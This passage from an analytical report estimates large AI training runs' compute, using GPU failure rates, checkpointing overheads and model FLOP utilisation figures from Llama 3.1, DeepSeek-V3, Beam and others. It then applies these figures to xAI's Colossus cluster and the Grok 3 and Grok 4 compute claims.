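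If one GPU fails, its group cannot finish the step. The other 127 groups cannot make the update without that group, so the whole job stops. A slow GPU also delays the job, because all the others wait for it at every step. Meta found that a single slow GPU could slow down thousands of others, and it built tools to find such GPUs. These slowdowns lower MFU without showing up as downtime.

Meta published a log of the interruptions over 54 days of the run. If all 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout, that period covers 21.2 million GPU-hours, more than two-thirds of the total. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops for things like firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automated systems dealt with the rest.

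GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 unexpected stops, or 64%. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, the high-speed memory attached to the chips caused 72, and smaller GPU categories made up the rest. (The paper prints 58.7%, apparently because it gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1% when 148 out of 419 is 35%.) Software bugs caused 54 stops, and network switches and cables caused 35. In six cases a chip had been producing wrong results without any error message.

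If effective training time was also over 90% during those 54 days, each interruption wasted less than 17 minutes on average, including repeated work. Developers limit this loss by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Saving more often reduces the work to repeat, but the chips may have to pause for each save.

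Repairs take much longer than restarts, but the time lost to restarting is the bigger problem. Patel and Nishball say that a technician needs at least several hours, and often days, to fix a broken server. Operators therefore swap in a running spare so that training can continue. At Meta's failure rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have about 47 unexpected stops a day. Even if every stop put an eight-GPU server out of action for three days, only about 140 of the 12,500 servers, just over 1%, would be missing at any time.

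### How often a larger cluster fails

If every server fails at the same average rate, doubling the number of servers halves the time between failures. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, using 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. The rule held well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, up to the largest they studied, which used around 4,000. They then used the rule to project the failure rate of larger jobs.

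| GPUs in the job | Time between failures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s | 47.7 days | Kokolis and colleagues, measured |
| 1,024 A100s | 7.9 hours | Kokolis and colleagues, measured |
| 16,384 A100s | 1.8 hours | Kokolis and colleagues, projected |
| 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | Llama log |
| 100,000 H100s | 30 minutes | scaled from the Llama log |
| 131,072 A100s | 14 minutes | Kokolis and colleagues, projected |

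The figure of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024 GPUs looks wrong, because Kokolis and colleagues also give about 10 hours for jobs on 4,000 GPUs, which should fail four times as often. Their projections use a rate of 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, which implies 29 hours at 1,024 GPUs, far longer than the measured 7.9. Meta's H100s failed even less often, at 3.8 failures per thousand server-days.

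The failure rate also varies between clusters and over time, so it isn't a fixed property of the hardware. The smaller A100 cluster had 2.3 failures per thousand server-days, about a third of the rate in the larger one. The larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year as a driver bug and a batch of bad network links came and went. A few bad servers can also cause many job failures. After the operators learned to identify servers that failed repeatedly and found 40 of them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

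In a better-known estimate, Patel and Nishball calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 H100s would have its first job failure after 26 minutes. They assumed that each GPU's network link lasts five years on average, and five years divided by 100,000 is 26.28 minutes. The estimate therefore depends on an assumed round number and covers only network links.

Judging by the Llama log, the estimate of 26 minutes between link failures seems too pessimistic. Network switches, cables and network cards stopped that job 42 times in 54 days, or once per 58 GPU-years. At that rate, the network would stop a 100,000-GPU job about once every five hours. Meta's cluster may have been past the early period when new parts fail most, and some link faults may not have stopped the job. The estimate is close to the 30 minutes between failures of all kinds at the log's rate, but only because that figure includes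 GPU and software failures.

### What failures do to uptime

Kokolis and colleagues provide a formula for the share of time a job spends making progress. For a long job that does not have to queue, it is:

**effective time ≈ (1 − (restart time + half the time between saves) ÷ time between failures) ÷ (1 + save time ÷ time between saves)**

The numerator subtracts the time lost to failures. Each failure loses the time needed to restart plus, on average, half the interval between checkpoints. The denominator accounts for the pauses to save checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints is roughly the square root of 2 × save time × time between failures.

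The Llama run had a failure every 186 minutes. If saving takes 10 seconds and restarting takes five minutes, the job should save about every eight minutes. It then loses nine of every 186 minutes, or 5%, to failures and another 2% to saving, which leaves 93% for training. The next table applies the formula to both cluster sizes, using the Llama failure rate and three guesses at the overheads.

| Save time and restart time | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
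|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes and 5 minutes | 77% | 43% |
| 10 seconds and 5 minutes | 93% | 74% |
| 10 seconds and 1 minute | 95% | 87% |

The 43% is only a rough estimate because the formula assumes that each failure wastes much less time than the job usually runs between failures. But the differences are large enough to be informative. Meta could not have reached its figure of over 90% with five-minute saves, which fits its statement that it cut both startup and checkpointing time. The same methods would not keep a 100,000-GPU job above 90%, because it fails six times as often and so needs each recovery to be much faster.

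Faster recovery from failures was available by 2024. A job usually saves a checkpoint about every hundred steps. Patel and Nishball calculate that on 100,000 GPUs with two-second steps, a failure just before the next save loses 229 GPU-days of work. A spare server can instead copy the model's current state from the memory of GPUs that are still working. This takes about 1.6 seconds, and the job loses at most one step. Patel and Nishball say most leading labs had adopted this method, while many smaller firms still restarted from checkpoints after every failure. Without it, they expected a cluster of this size to spend more time restarting than training, which is about what the first row of the table shows.

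*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) presents Meta's system for exchanging data within clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and reports large gains in communication efficiency on Llama 4, the next generation of the model. Faster communication shortens the wait in each step, which supports the idea that MFU can be sustained at that scale. These gains don't show what share of the time such a job keeps running, and the right-hand column of the table remains an extrapolation from 16,384 GPUs.

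### Scaling to 100,000 H100s

A hundred days on 100,000 H100s is 240 million GPU-hours, 7.8 times as many as the Llama run used. Scaling its compute by the same factor gives

3.79 × 10²⁵ × 240 ÷ 30.84 = 2.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or about 3.0 × 10²⁶. This is half the 6 × 10²⁶ in SemiAnalysis's projection, which assumed FP8 and no downtime. It is 13% below the same projection redone in BF16.

The estimate assumes that uptime does not fall as the cluster grows. If the larger cluster has Meta's failure rate and the overheads in the last row of the table, its effective time falls from 95% to 87%, and the estimate drops to 2.7 × 10²⁶. With five-minute restarts, the estimate drops to 2.4 × 10²⁶. A developer that recovers faster than Meta did in 2024 could avoid most of this loss.

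The scaling also assumes that the chips work as efficiently in a job six times as large. Meta's MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. It kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each group of GPUs had 16 texts to work on per step instead of 32. The servers in a group work like an assembly line, with the later ones idle until the first text reaches them and the earlier ones idle after the last text has passed. With fewer texts per step, this idle time takes up a larger share of the step. On 100,000 GPUs, the same model and batch would leave each group with two or three texts. If the idle time explains the whole drop from 43% to 41%, MFU would fall below 30%. In practice, a developer with that much compute would limit this loss by training a larger model, with each copy spread over more GPUs, or by using bigger batches, though too large a batch makes training less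 effective.

The count of 100,000 has to refer to the chips used in the run. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, but the job used at most 16,384 of them. Multiplying the full cluster size by the length of the run and 35% utilization would have overestimated the compute by about half.

The 35% utilisation is also for a dense model trained in BF16. Multiplying it by the FP8 peak would again give 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Meta reported no utilisation for FP8.

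## What utilisation other training runs have reported

Llama 3.1, a dense model trained on H100s, had a whole-run utilisation of 35%. Developers of other models have reported figures between 8% and 55%. Much of that spread comes from differences in chips, model design and how developers calculate utilisation. An analyst has to account for these differences before applying any of the figures to a facility.

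### The published figures

Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on PaLM, where it reported 46% for a dense model with 540 billion parameters on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. In 2024 ByteDance reported 55% for its training system MegaScale when training a dense model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs. The 40% that analysts assume for a 100,000-H100 cluster looks cautious by comparison.

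Most later figures are lower. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in FP8 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a company paper, gives an MFU of 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts attention. Meta's 2025 announcement of Llama 4 is usually quoted as giving 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. Two mixture-of-experts models from 2026, EngGPT2 (a small model from the Italian company Engineering Group) and Beam (a larger one from the AI company Reflection), had much lower utilisation.

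| Model and year | Chips in the run | Format | Peak used as denominator | Reported utilisation | What the figure averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | BF16 | 46% | Speed while training |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 Nvidia GPUs (A100 generation) | 16-bit | 16-bit | 55% | Speed while training |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | BF16 | BF16 | 38–43% | Speed in three configurations |
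| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | Mostly FP8 | BF16 | 39% or 44% | Speed while training |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | FP8 | None given | 390 trillion FLOP/s | Not stated |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | Up to 512 A100s | 16-bit | 16-bit | 21% (best 31%) | Main training stage |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 B300s | Mostly BF16 | BF16 | 21% or 18% | Steady speed, or all steps that ran |

None of these figures clearly includes downtime. The two FP8 runs are also hard to compare with the rest, because their utilisation depends on which peak is used as the denominator. If Meta used H100s, 390 trillion FLOP/s is 39% of the BF16 peak but 20% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek divides by the BF16 peak, so its 39% looks like an ordinary 16-bit result even though the chips did most of their work in FP8, which has twice the peak.

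### The same runs on one basis

Active parameters, training tokens and GPU-hours are public for four of these models, which is enough to calculate whole-run utilisation. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent language models, DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800-hours. Operation counting gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

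The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek equates 432 trillion FLOP/s with 43.7% utilisation, which implies a BF16 peak of 988 trillion FLOP/s. At that peak, 2.788 million GPU-hours could have delivered 9.93 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run achieved 33% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak.

DeepSeek's measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day provides a check. It works out at 342 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the BF16 peak. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, which leaves only 4% of the reported hours for downtime and the later stages of training. The run may have hardly ever stopped, since at Meta's failure rate a job of this size would fail only about once a day. Another possibility is that DeepSeek calculated the hours from the measured speed, in which case 33% utilisation is a little too high for the whole run.

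This 35% is lower than DeepSeek's own 39% and 44% mainly because the factor of 6 leaves out the attention calculation. DeepSeek gets 39% by counting only the half of that calculation that a language model needs, and 44% by counting all of it, following a convention from older training software. The same measured speed therefore gives three utilisation figures, the highest about a quarter above the lowest.

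The next table counts six operations per active parameter per token for all four models and divides by every GPU-hour in the run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million (H100) | 341 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million (H800) | 327 | 33% |
| EngGPT2 | 4.5 × 10²² | 0.25 million (A100) | 50 | 16% |
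| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.23 million (B300) | 287 | 13% |

EngGPT2's developers report 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is 27% more than the operation count because they calculated it from GPU-hours and MFU. Attention and a rounded parameter count could explain part of the difference. The model has only 3 billion active parameters, so it is a poor guide to large runs.

Beam is more relevant because it needed almost exactly as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The B300 has 2.3 times the BF16 peak of an H800, so scaling by peak throughput would have predicted about 1.25 million GPU-hours for Beam. It took 3.23 million, 2.6 times that estimate and more than DeepSeek-V3 took on the older H800.

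Downtime accounts for part of the shortfall. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the run's goodput as 77%, which is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that survived into the final model. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times in 21.9 days. It typically took 10 minutes to restart training and another 34 to return to 90% of its usual speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before reaching full speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Multiplying the 18% average MFU by 77% gives 14%. If the 77% covers only the 20.2 days left after subtracting the other work, utilisation over the full period is 12.8%, which matches the operation count.

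Reflection fixed many of these problems before the last fifth of the run, when goodput rose to 92%. A second run on the same cluster would probably achieve utilisation above 13%, perhaps 17% to 19% if its MFU stayed between 18% and 21%.

Each of Beam's racks holds 72 GPUs, but the training job used 64 and kept the other eight as spares that ran lower-priority work. An outsider who counted racks and assumed that every GPU was training Beam would have overstated the number of chips in the run by an eighth.

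### What FP8 runs imply for 100,000 H100s

SemiAnalysis's projection of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumes 35% of the FP8 peak. The two large FP8 runs with public figures come out at 17% and 20%. At 20%, the cluster delivers

1.98 × 10²⁰ × 0.20 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in 100 days, the same as the projection for BF16 at 40%. The only public evidence from full-scale runs therefore gives no reason to credit a developer with much more compute because it trains in FP8.

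The 17% slightly understates DeepSeek's utilisation, because only part of the arithmetic was in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method as a mixed-precision framework. If the attention arithmetic, about 11% of the total, ran in BF16 and the rest in FP8, the effective peak was about 1,780 trillion FLOP/s. Including attention, DeepSeek then reached 22% of that peak, which is still far below 35%.

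DeepSeek-V3 trained at the same speed per chip as Meta's dense model, and that speed is what an outsider needs to estimate how much compute a cluster delivered. FP8 probably did make DeepSeek's run faster than it would have been in BF16, since DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's speed despite being a mixture-of-experts model trained on chips with slow links.

Benchmarks that Patel and Nishball published in 2025 suggest that FP8 can do better. Llama 3 405B trained at 54% MFU in BF16 and 43% in FP8, on up to 2,304 H100s. At those rates, FP8 is about 1.6 times as fast as BF16. If a real FP8 run could hold 43% for 100 days on 100,000 H100s, it would deliver 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than SemiAnalysis projected.

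Real runs don't sustain benchmark speeds, though. Meta trained the same model in BF16 with an MFU of 41%, and its utilisation over the whole run was 35%, about two-thirds of the benchmark's 54%. Some of the gap comes from software that Meta didn't have in 2024, but the benchmark also leaves out downtime and used a seventh as many chips. Reducing the FP8 figure by the same proportion gives 27% utilisation and a total of 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

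That is a reasonable upper estimate for a dense model, but developers now mostly train mixture-of-experts models. Beam's report compares Beam with seven other recent models, and all eight are mixture-of-experts models. These are harder to train at high utilisation, and no public FP8 run of one has reached 27% of the FP8 peak.

Private runs could still be more efficient than public ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have large engineering teams and a strong reason to optimise, and they publish very little about it. The best evidence is a remark by a researcher at one of xAI's competitors, quoted in The Information's 2026 article *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. The researcher said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40% utilisation. The article doesn't give the denominator. If it is the BF16 peak, most private runs are no better than Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3,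 but 40% would be an excellent result for any developer that divides by the FP8 peak.

Utilisation may also be improving over time. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year across the 22 models with estimates, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Two years at that rate would raise it from 35% to 42%. The trend is too weak to justify a correction because the sample is small and the interval includes no change. Epoch AI also left utilisation out of its account of why training compute has grown.

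### What lowers utilisation

DeepSeek reported that each training step took 19.9 seconds. GPUs spent 2.1 of those seconds idle, waiting for work from the GPUs that handle other layers of the model. Updating the parameters took another 0.3 seconds. Eliminating the waiting time would have raised DeepSeek's MFU only from 39% to 43%, so most of the loss occurs while the chips are nominally working.

Much of that loss comes from moving data. In a mixture-of-experts model, different GPUs hold different experts, so the GPUs have to send each token's data to the ones holding its experts and collect the results, layer after layer. Only a few experts process each token, which leaves less computation to overlap with the communication. Reflection kept this traffic within racks, where the links between GPUs are fastest.

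A weak system also seems to lower MFU more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. Patel and Nishball found that one type of H100 server in Google's cloud had an MFU 10% below average for a dense model of about 70 billion parameters, and 15% to 20% below average for a mixture-of-experts model.

Utilisation also depends on the size of the matrices, because GPUs process them in fixed-size tiles and fill the unused edges with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured the extra work at 2% to 3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices, but it could exceed 50% for small ones. Splitting a model over more chips makes the matrices smaller. In their benchmark of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, Patel and Nishball divided each layer among four GPUs instead of the eight in a server, because using all eight would have halved one dimension of the matrices and slowed the run. Models with many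 small experts have a similar problem.

Longer texts lower the reported MFU further. Beam's fell to 13.7% when Reflection extended the training texts to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. EngGPT2's was 14% in its long-context stage. Longer texts require more communication because several GPUs have to share each text, but part of Beam's fall occurs because Reflection leaves attention out of its MFU. Attention makes up much more of the arithmetic in long texts, so the chips' actual utilisation at 512,000 tokens was higher than 7.7%. These stages are short and hardly affect the total for a run. EngGPT2's lowest figure, 8%, comes from a different stage, which used selected data for reasoning and only 64 GPUs.

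Even with perfect software, power limits hold an H100 to about 74% of its BF16 peak, so Llama 3.1's MFU of 41% was more than half of what the chips could sustain. Lower-precision formats also gain less speed than their nominal ratings suggest. On Nvidia's newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured large FP8 multiplications at about 1.8 times the speed of BF16, partly because the chip has to process extra scaling factors that keep 8-bit numbers accurate.

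Some losses come from mistakes. In one of the Nvidia jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, someone had left a debugging option on, and removing it made the job's utilisation 2.5 times as high. Reflection found that a small routine was occupying parts of the chip that the communication software needed, and replacing it shortened each step by 10%. An outsider could not detect either problem from a chip count or a power bill.

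This affects new chips most because their software has had the least testing. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark on 128 H100s, utilisation rose from 34% with the software of January 2024 to 54% with that of December 2024 in BF16, and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8, on the same hardware. H100s had already been in widespread use for about a year when the improvement began.

Early training on the GB200 was also difficult. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that even the most advanced developers had not yet managed a very large training run on racks of 72 GB200s. The copper connections inside the racks were unreliable, and the tools for diagnosing faults were poor. Beam's 21% utilisation on the B300, a chip from the same family, may mean that software for these systems still had room to improve in 2026.

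A facility's H100-equivalent count rises as soon as the operator installs new chips, but the software to use them becomes available over the following year or two. Scaling by peak throughput is therefore least reliable for the newest sites.

### Errors in the reported MFU

An MFU reported in good faith can still be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared the MFU reported for 608 training jobs on H100s with estimates from hardware counters. The averages were 25.1% and 25.0%, but the two figures for a given job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 points for 7% of jobs.

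The larger jobs were more consistent, with an average difference below five points for every group of jobs on 768 or more GPUs. The worst errors came from formulas that did not fit the model. Besides the job whose experts worked on compressed data, Pedersen and colleagues found a group of models that combined several types of layer. The software had treated every layer as attention followed by a dense network and reported 24.5%, while the counters indicated 15.6%. After a correction, the software reported about 18% for later runs of a similar model, within a point of the counters.

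The counters are an imperfect standard because they include recomputation and padding. One video model had a reported MFU of 26%, compared with 34% from the counters. Repeated forward passes explained nearly all of the gap, and the lower figure was the correct MFU. The safest way for an outsider to check a surprising MFU is to recalculate it from active parameters, tokens and GPU-hours, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Beam. A five-point difference matters more at low utilisation, changing an estimate by 14% if the true figure is 35% and by 38% if it is 13%.

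### xAI's 11% and other fleet averages

xAI has the lowest figure of any large developer. The Information reported that it had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its MFU had been around 11% "in recent weeks", citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A rival researcher called this appallingly low. The memo came from Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president after SpaceX bought the company. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that he called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it within two months.

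Neither article explains which GPUs the 11% average covers. It could cover only those running training jobs, which would fit Nicolls's reference to training performance, or all 500,000, including idle chips and those doing other work. In the second case, the average would be roughly the share of chips that were training multiplied by their MFU. If half were training at 22% MFU, the average would be 11%.

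Idle chips are plausibly part of the explanation. The Information notes that AI research uses GPUs in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study results and decide what to try next. *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half of its computing capacity during 2025. That was before the memo, so the two figures can't simply be combined. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centres. Those problems would lower the MFU of any job spread across several sites.

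Comparing xAI's reported 11% with the best published runs makes the company look worse than it was. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) compares the 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Those numbers match Llama 3.1's MFU on 8,192 GPUs and PaLM's in 2022, so they almost certainly describe individual runs, not whole companies. A fairer comparison is Pedersen and colleagues' finding that training jobs in a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, although only a fifth of workloads had a reported MFU. Nvidia considered 35% to 50% healthy.

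An analyst should not use a fleet average as the utilisation of one run in the facility formula. The formula's run share already excludes chips that are idle or doing other work, so multiplying a run share of 50% by a fleet average of 11% may count the same idle chips twice. In the example above, this would halve the estimate. The 11% is more useful as a warning that a developer with a huge number of GPUs can deliver much less training compute than their peak performance suggests.

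### A range for large pretraining runs

The evidence supports a central estimate of 35% of the BF16 peak for a large H100 run that trains in BF16, including downtime. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 35% and 33% respectively, despite differences in model design, number format and network links. A reasonable low estimate is 25%, which allows for more downtime on a larger cluster and is also the average MFU of the 608 Nvidia jobs. The high estimate is about 45%, which starts from the 54% BF16 benchmark and assumes that whole-run utilisation is lower than MFU by the same proportion as in Meta's run.

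For FP8, the central estimate is 20% of the FP8 peak, which assumes that private developers achieve somewhat higher utilisation than the 17% DeepSeek averaged over its whole run. The low estimate of 15% is just below DeepSeek's result, and the high estimate of 28% is close to the discounted benchmark for a dense model.

B300s need a separate, wider range. The low estimate is the 13% that Beam achieved, and 20% is slightly above what the same cluster might have managed after Reflection's fixes. Utilisation could reach 30% if software improvements speed up training on the B300 as much as they did on the H100 during 2024.

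| Chip and format | Whole-run utilisation (low, central, high) | FLOP from 100,000 chips in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, share of BF16 peak | 25%, 35%, 45% | 2.1, 3.0 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, share of FP8 peak | 15%, 20%, 28% | 2.6, 3.4 and 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
| B300, share of BF16 peak | 13%, 20%, 30% | 2.5, 3.9 and 5.8 × 10²⁶ |

These ranges are judgements based on a handful of runs, and the B300 range is based mostly on one. For an H100 cluster whose number format is unknown, the best single estimate is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ is plausible. To reach SemiAnalysis's figure of 6 × 10²⁶, a developer would have to sustain 35% of the FP8 peak for the whole run, about twice the share DeepSeek achieved on a cluster one-fiftieth the size.

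## Grok 3 and Grok 4 on xAI's Colossus

xAI trained its language models Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus, the Memphis cluster that started out with 100,000 H100s. Grok 3, released in February 2025, is therefore the closest real counterpart to the run that SemiAnalysis projected in 2024. It is much harder to check than Llama 3.1. xAI's announcements give no parameter count or number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company can count the operations. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article about the launch, adds that xAI did not disclose the amount of processing either. Outsiders have to work from the hardware, the dates and a few remarks by Elon Musk and his staff.

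### The size of Colossus and when it grew

On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that Colossus had come online over the weekend with 100,000 H100s, 122 days after work began. In the same post (quoted in Fortune, 2024), he said the cluster would double to 200,000 chips within a few months, including 50,000 H200s. NVIDIA later confirmed that xAI was doubling the site to 200,000 GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

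It is unclear when the doubling finished. Buntz (2025) described it as complete in February 2025, and *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI's announcement of the model, mentions plans to train larger models on "our 200,000 GPU cluster". But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that, according to xAI, the count had passed 200,000 in May. The earlier statements may have included chips that xAI had installed but was not yet using. An analyst who assumes 200,000 working chips from February could overestimate the GPU-hours for those three months by up to a factor of two.

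By September 2025 the site had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s, according to the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). This is consistent with Musk's figure of more than 230,000 GPUs training Grok, reported in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. Because Grok is a family of models, his figure describes the site rather than any single run.

For training compute, an H200 counts as one H100, because Buntz lists the same top FP8 speed for both chips. The H200's advantage is larger and faster memory. Fortune called the H200s roughly twice as powerful as H100s, but counting the 50,000 H200s double would inflate the size of the 200,000-chip cluster by a quarter.

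### What xAI claimed about Grok 3

The most useful claim is that Grok 3 took about 200 million GPU-hours. Buntz qualifies the number with "reportedly", while Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes it to xAI and places the run on 100,000 H100s. xAI's written announcement does not include the number. Neither article explains whether the hours cover pretraining alone or also other work, such as the smaller Grok 3 mini, the reasoning versions and runs that xAI abandoned. The number is exactly 100,000 chips times 2,000 hours, so it may be a rough multiplication done for a presentation.

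The dates leave enough time for the reported 200 million GPU-hours. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes a post in which Musk said pretraining was complete, and Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* dates this to early January 2025. That was about 125 days after the cluster came online, long enough for 100,000 chips to supply 300 million GPU-hours. If the reported figure is right, Grok 3 used two-thirds of them. The run may have started late or shared the cluster with other jobs. Buntz mentions that xAI's engineers had to deal with mismatched firmware and faulty cables while setting up the site.

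xAI also compared Grok 3 with what came before it. The comparison is usually quoted as "ten times the compute", but the sources disagree about what grew tenfold.

| Source of the claim | What grew | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's post, via Tom's Hardware | Pretraining compute, compared with Grok 2 | 10 times |
| xAI's livestream, via SiliconANGLE | Training compute, compared with Grok 2 | 10 to 15 times |
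| xAI, written announcement | Compute, compared with previous state-of-the-art models | 10 times |
| Smartprix | GPU-hours, compared with Grok 2 | 10 times |
| Buntz | Power of the supercomputer, compared with xAI's previous one | 10 times, or nearer 15 |

The last version is nearly useless for estimating a run, because a supercomputer ten times as powerful does ten times the work only if it runs for as long. The comparison with state-of-the-art models is only slightly more useful, because xAI doesn't name the models and would have had to guess the compute of most rivals, which had not published it. Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so ten times the state of the art could mean anything from 3.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶. The comparisons with Grok 2 are more informative because xAI knew how much compute both of its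 models used.

### Two totals for Grok 3

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the first model in Epoch AI's dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk, with details in a separate document. Epoch AI labels the estimate high-precision, the same label it gives its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

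The reported GPU-hours provide a test. At the H100's BF16 peak, they could have delivered

200 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or 1.42 × 10²⁷ at the FP8 peak. Reaching 4.6 × 10²⁶ would therefore have taken 65% of the BF16 peak or 32% of the FP8 peak. No large run with public figures has come near 65%, and 32% is above the range of 15% to 28% that the evidence supports for FP8. It would also be a surprising result for a company whose whole fleet reportedly averaged about 11% a year later.

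Analysts on internet forums have argued for a lower total of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which they get by multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by Musk's factor of ten. Reaching that total requires 42% of peak BF16 throughput or 21% of peak FP8 throughput, both ordinary for a well-run job.

The two estimates for Grok 3 are closer than they look, because both are consistent with the range that xAI's researchers gave on the livestream. Epoch AI's figure is 15.3 times its Grok 2 figure, which puts it at the top of that range, while the forum figure is at the bottom. If Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3 took 15 times as much, the total for Grok 3 must be close to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

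The 200 million GPU-hour figure may also be too low. If all 100,000 chips had worked on Grok 3 from the day the cluster came online until early January, reaching Epoch AI's total would require only ordinary utilisation.

| GPU-hours | Utilisation needed for 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Utilisation needed for 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million (reported) | 42% of BF16 peak, 21% of FP8 peak | 65% of BF16 peak, 32% of FP8 peak |
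| 300 million (whole cluster, 125 days) | 28% of BF16 peak, 14% of FP8 peak | 43% of BF16 peak, 22% of FP8 peak |

Alternatively, xAI may have honestly given both multiples because they describe different stages of training. Musk's "10" in January was about pretraining, and xAI then had six weeks to train the model further before launch. Six weeks on 100,000 chips would add 100 million GPU-hours to the reported 200 million, raising the multiple from 10 to 15. This is a guess, and it probably overstates the increase, because some of those weeks went on reinforcement learning, which yields fewer FLOP per hour.

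For pretraining, 3 × 10²⁶ is the better estimate. It matches what Musk said when pretraining ended and fits the reported hours at a plausible utilisation. Epoch AI's 4.6 × 10²⁶ could be right if it covers all the training up to the launch, or if the run took more hours than the press reported. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for estimates based on a guessed utilisation.

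Neither total measures how efficiently xAI used its chips. If Grok 3 took ten times Grok 2's compute and, as Smartprix says, ten times its GPU-hours, the 42% is Grok 2's utilisation carried over. xAI has not published Grok 2's utilisation.

Grok 3 is more useful as evidence of how many chips a developer can use and for how long. It suggests that a developer with a new 100,000-H100 cluster could use about 200 million GPU-hours to train one model within four months of switching the cluster on. SemiAnalysis assumed 240 million in its 100-day projection.

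### The claims about Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and attributed most of its progress to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program scores its answers, and the training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes running it on the 200,000-GPU cluster "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before.

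According to R&D World, Musk said at the launch that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, for "100 times more training than Grok 2".

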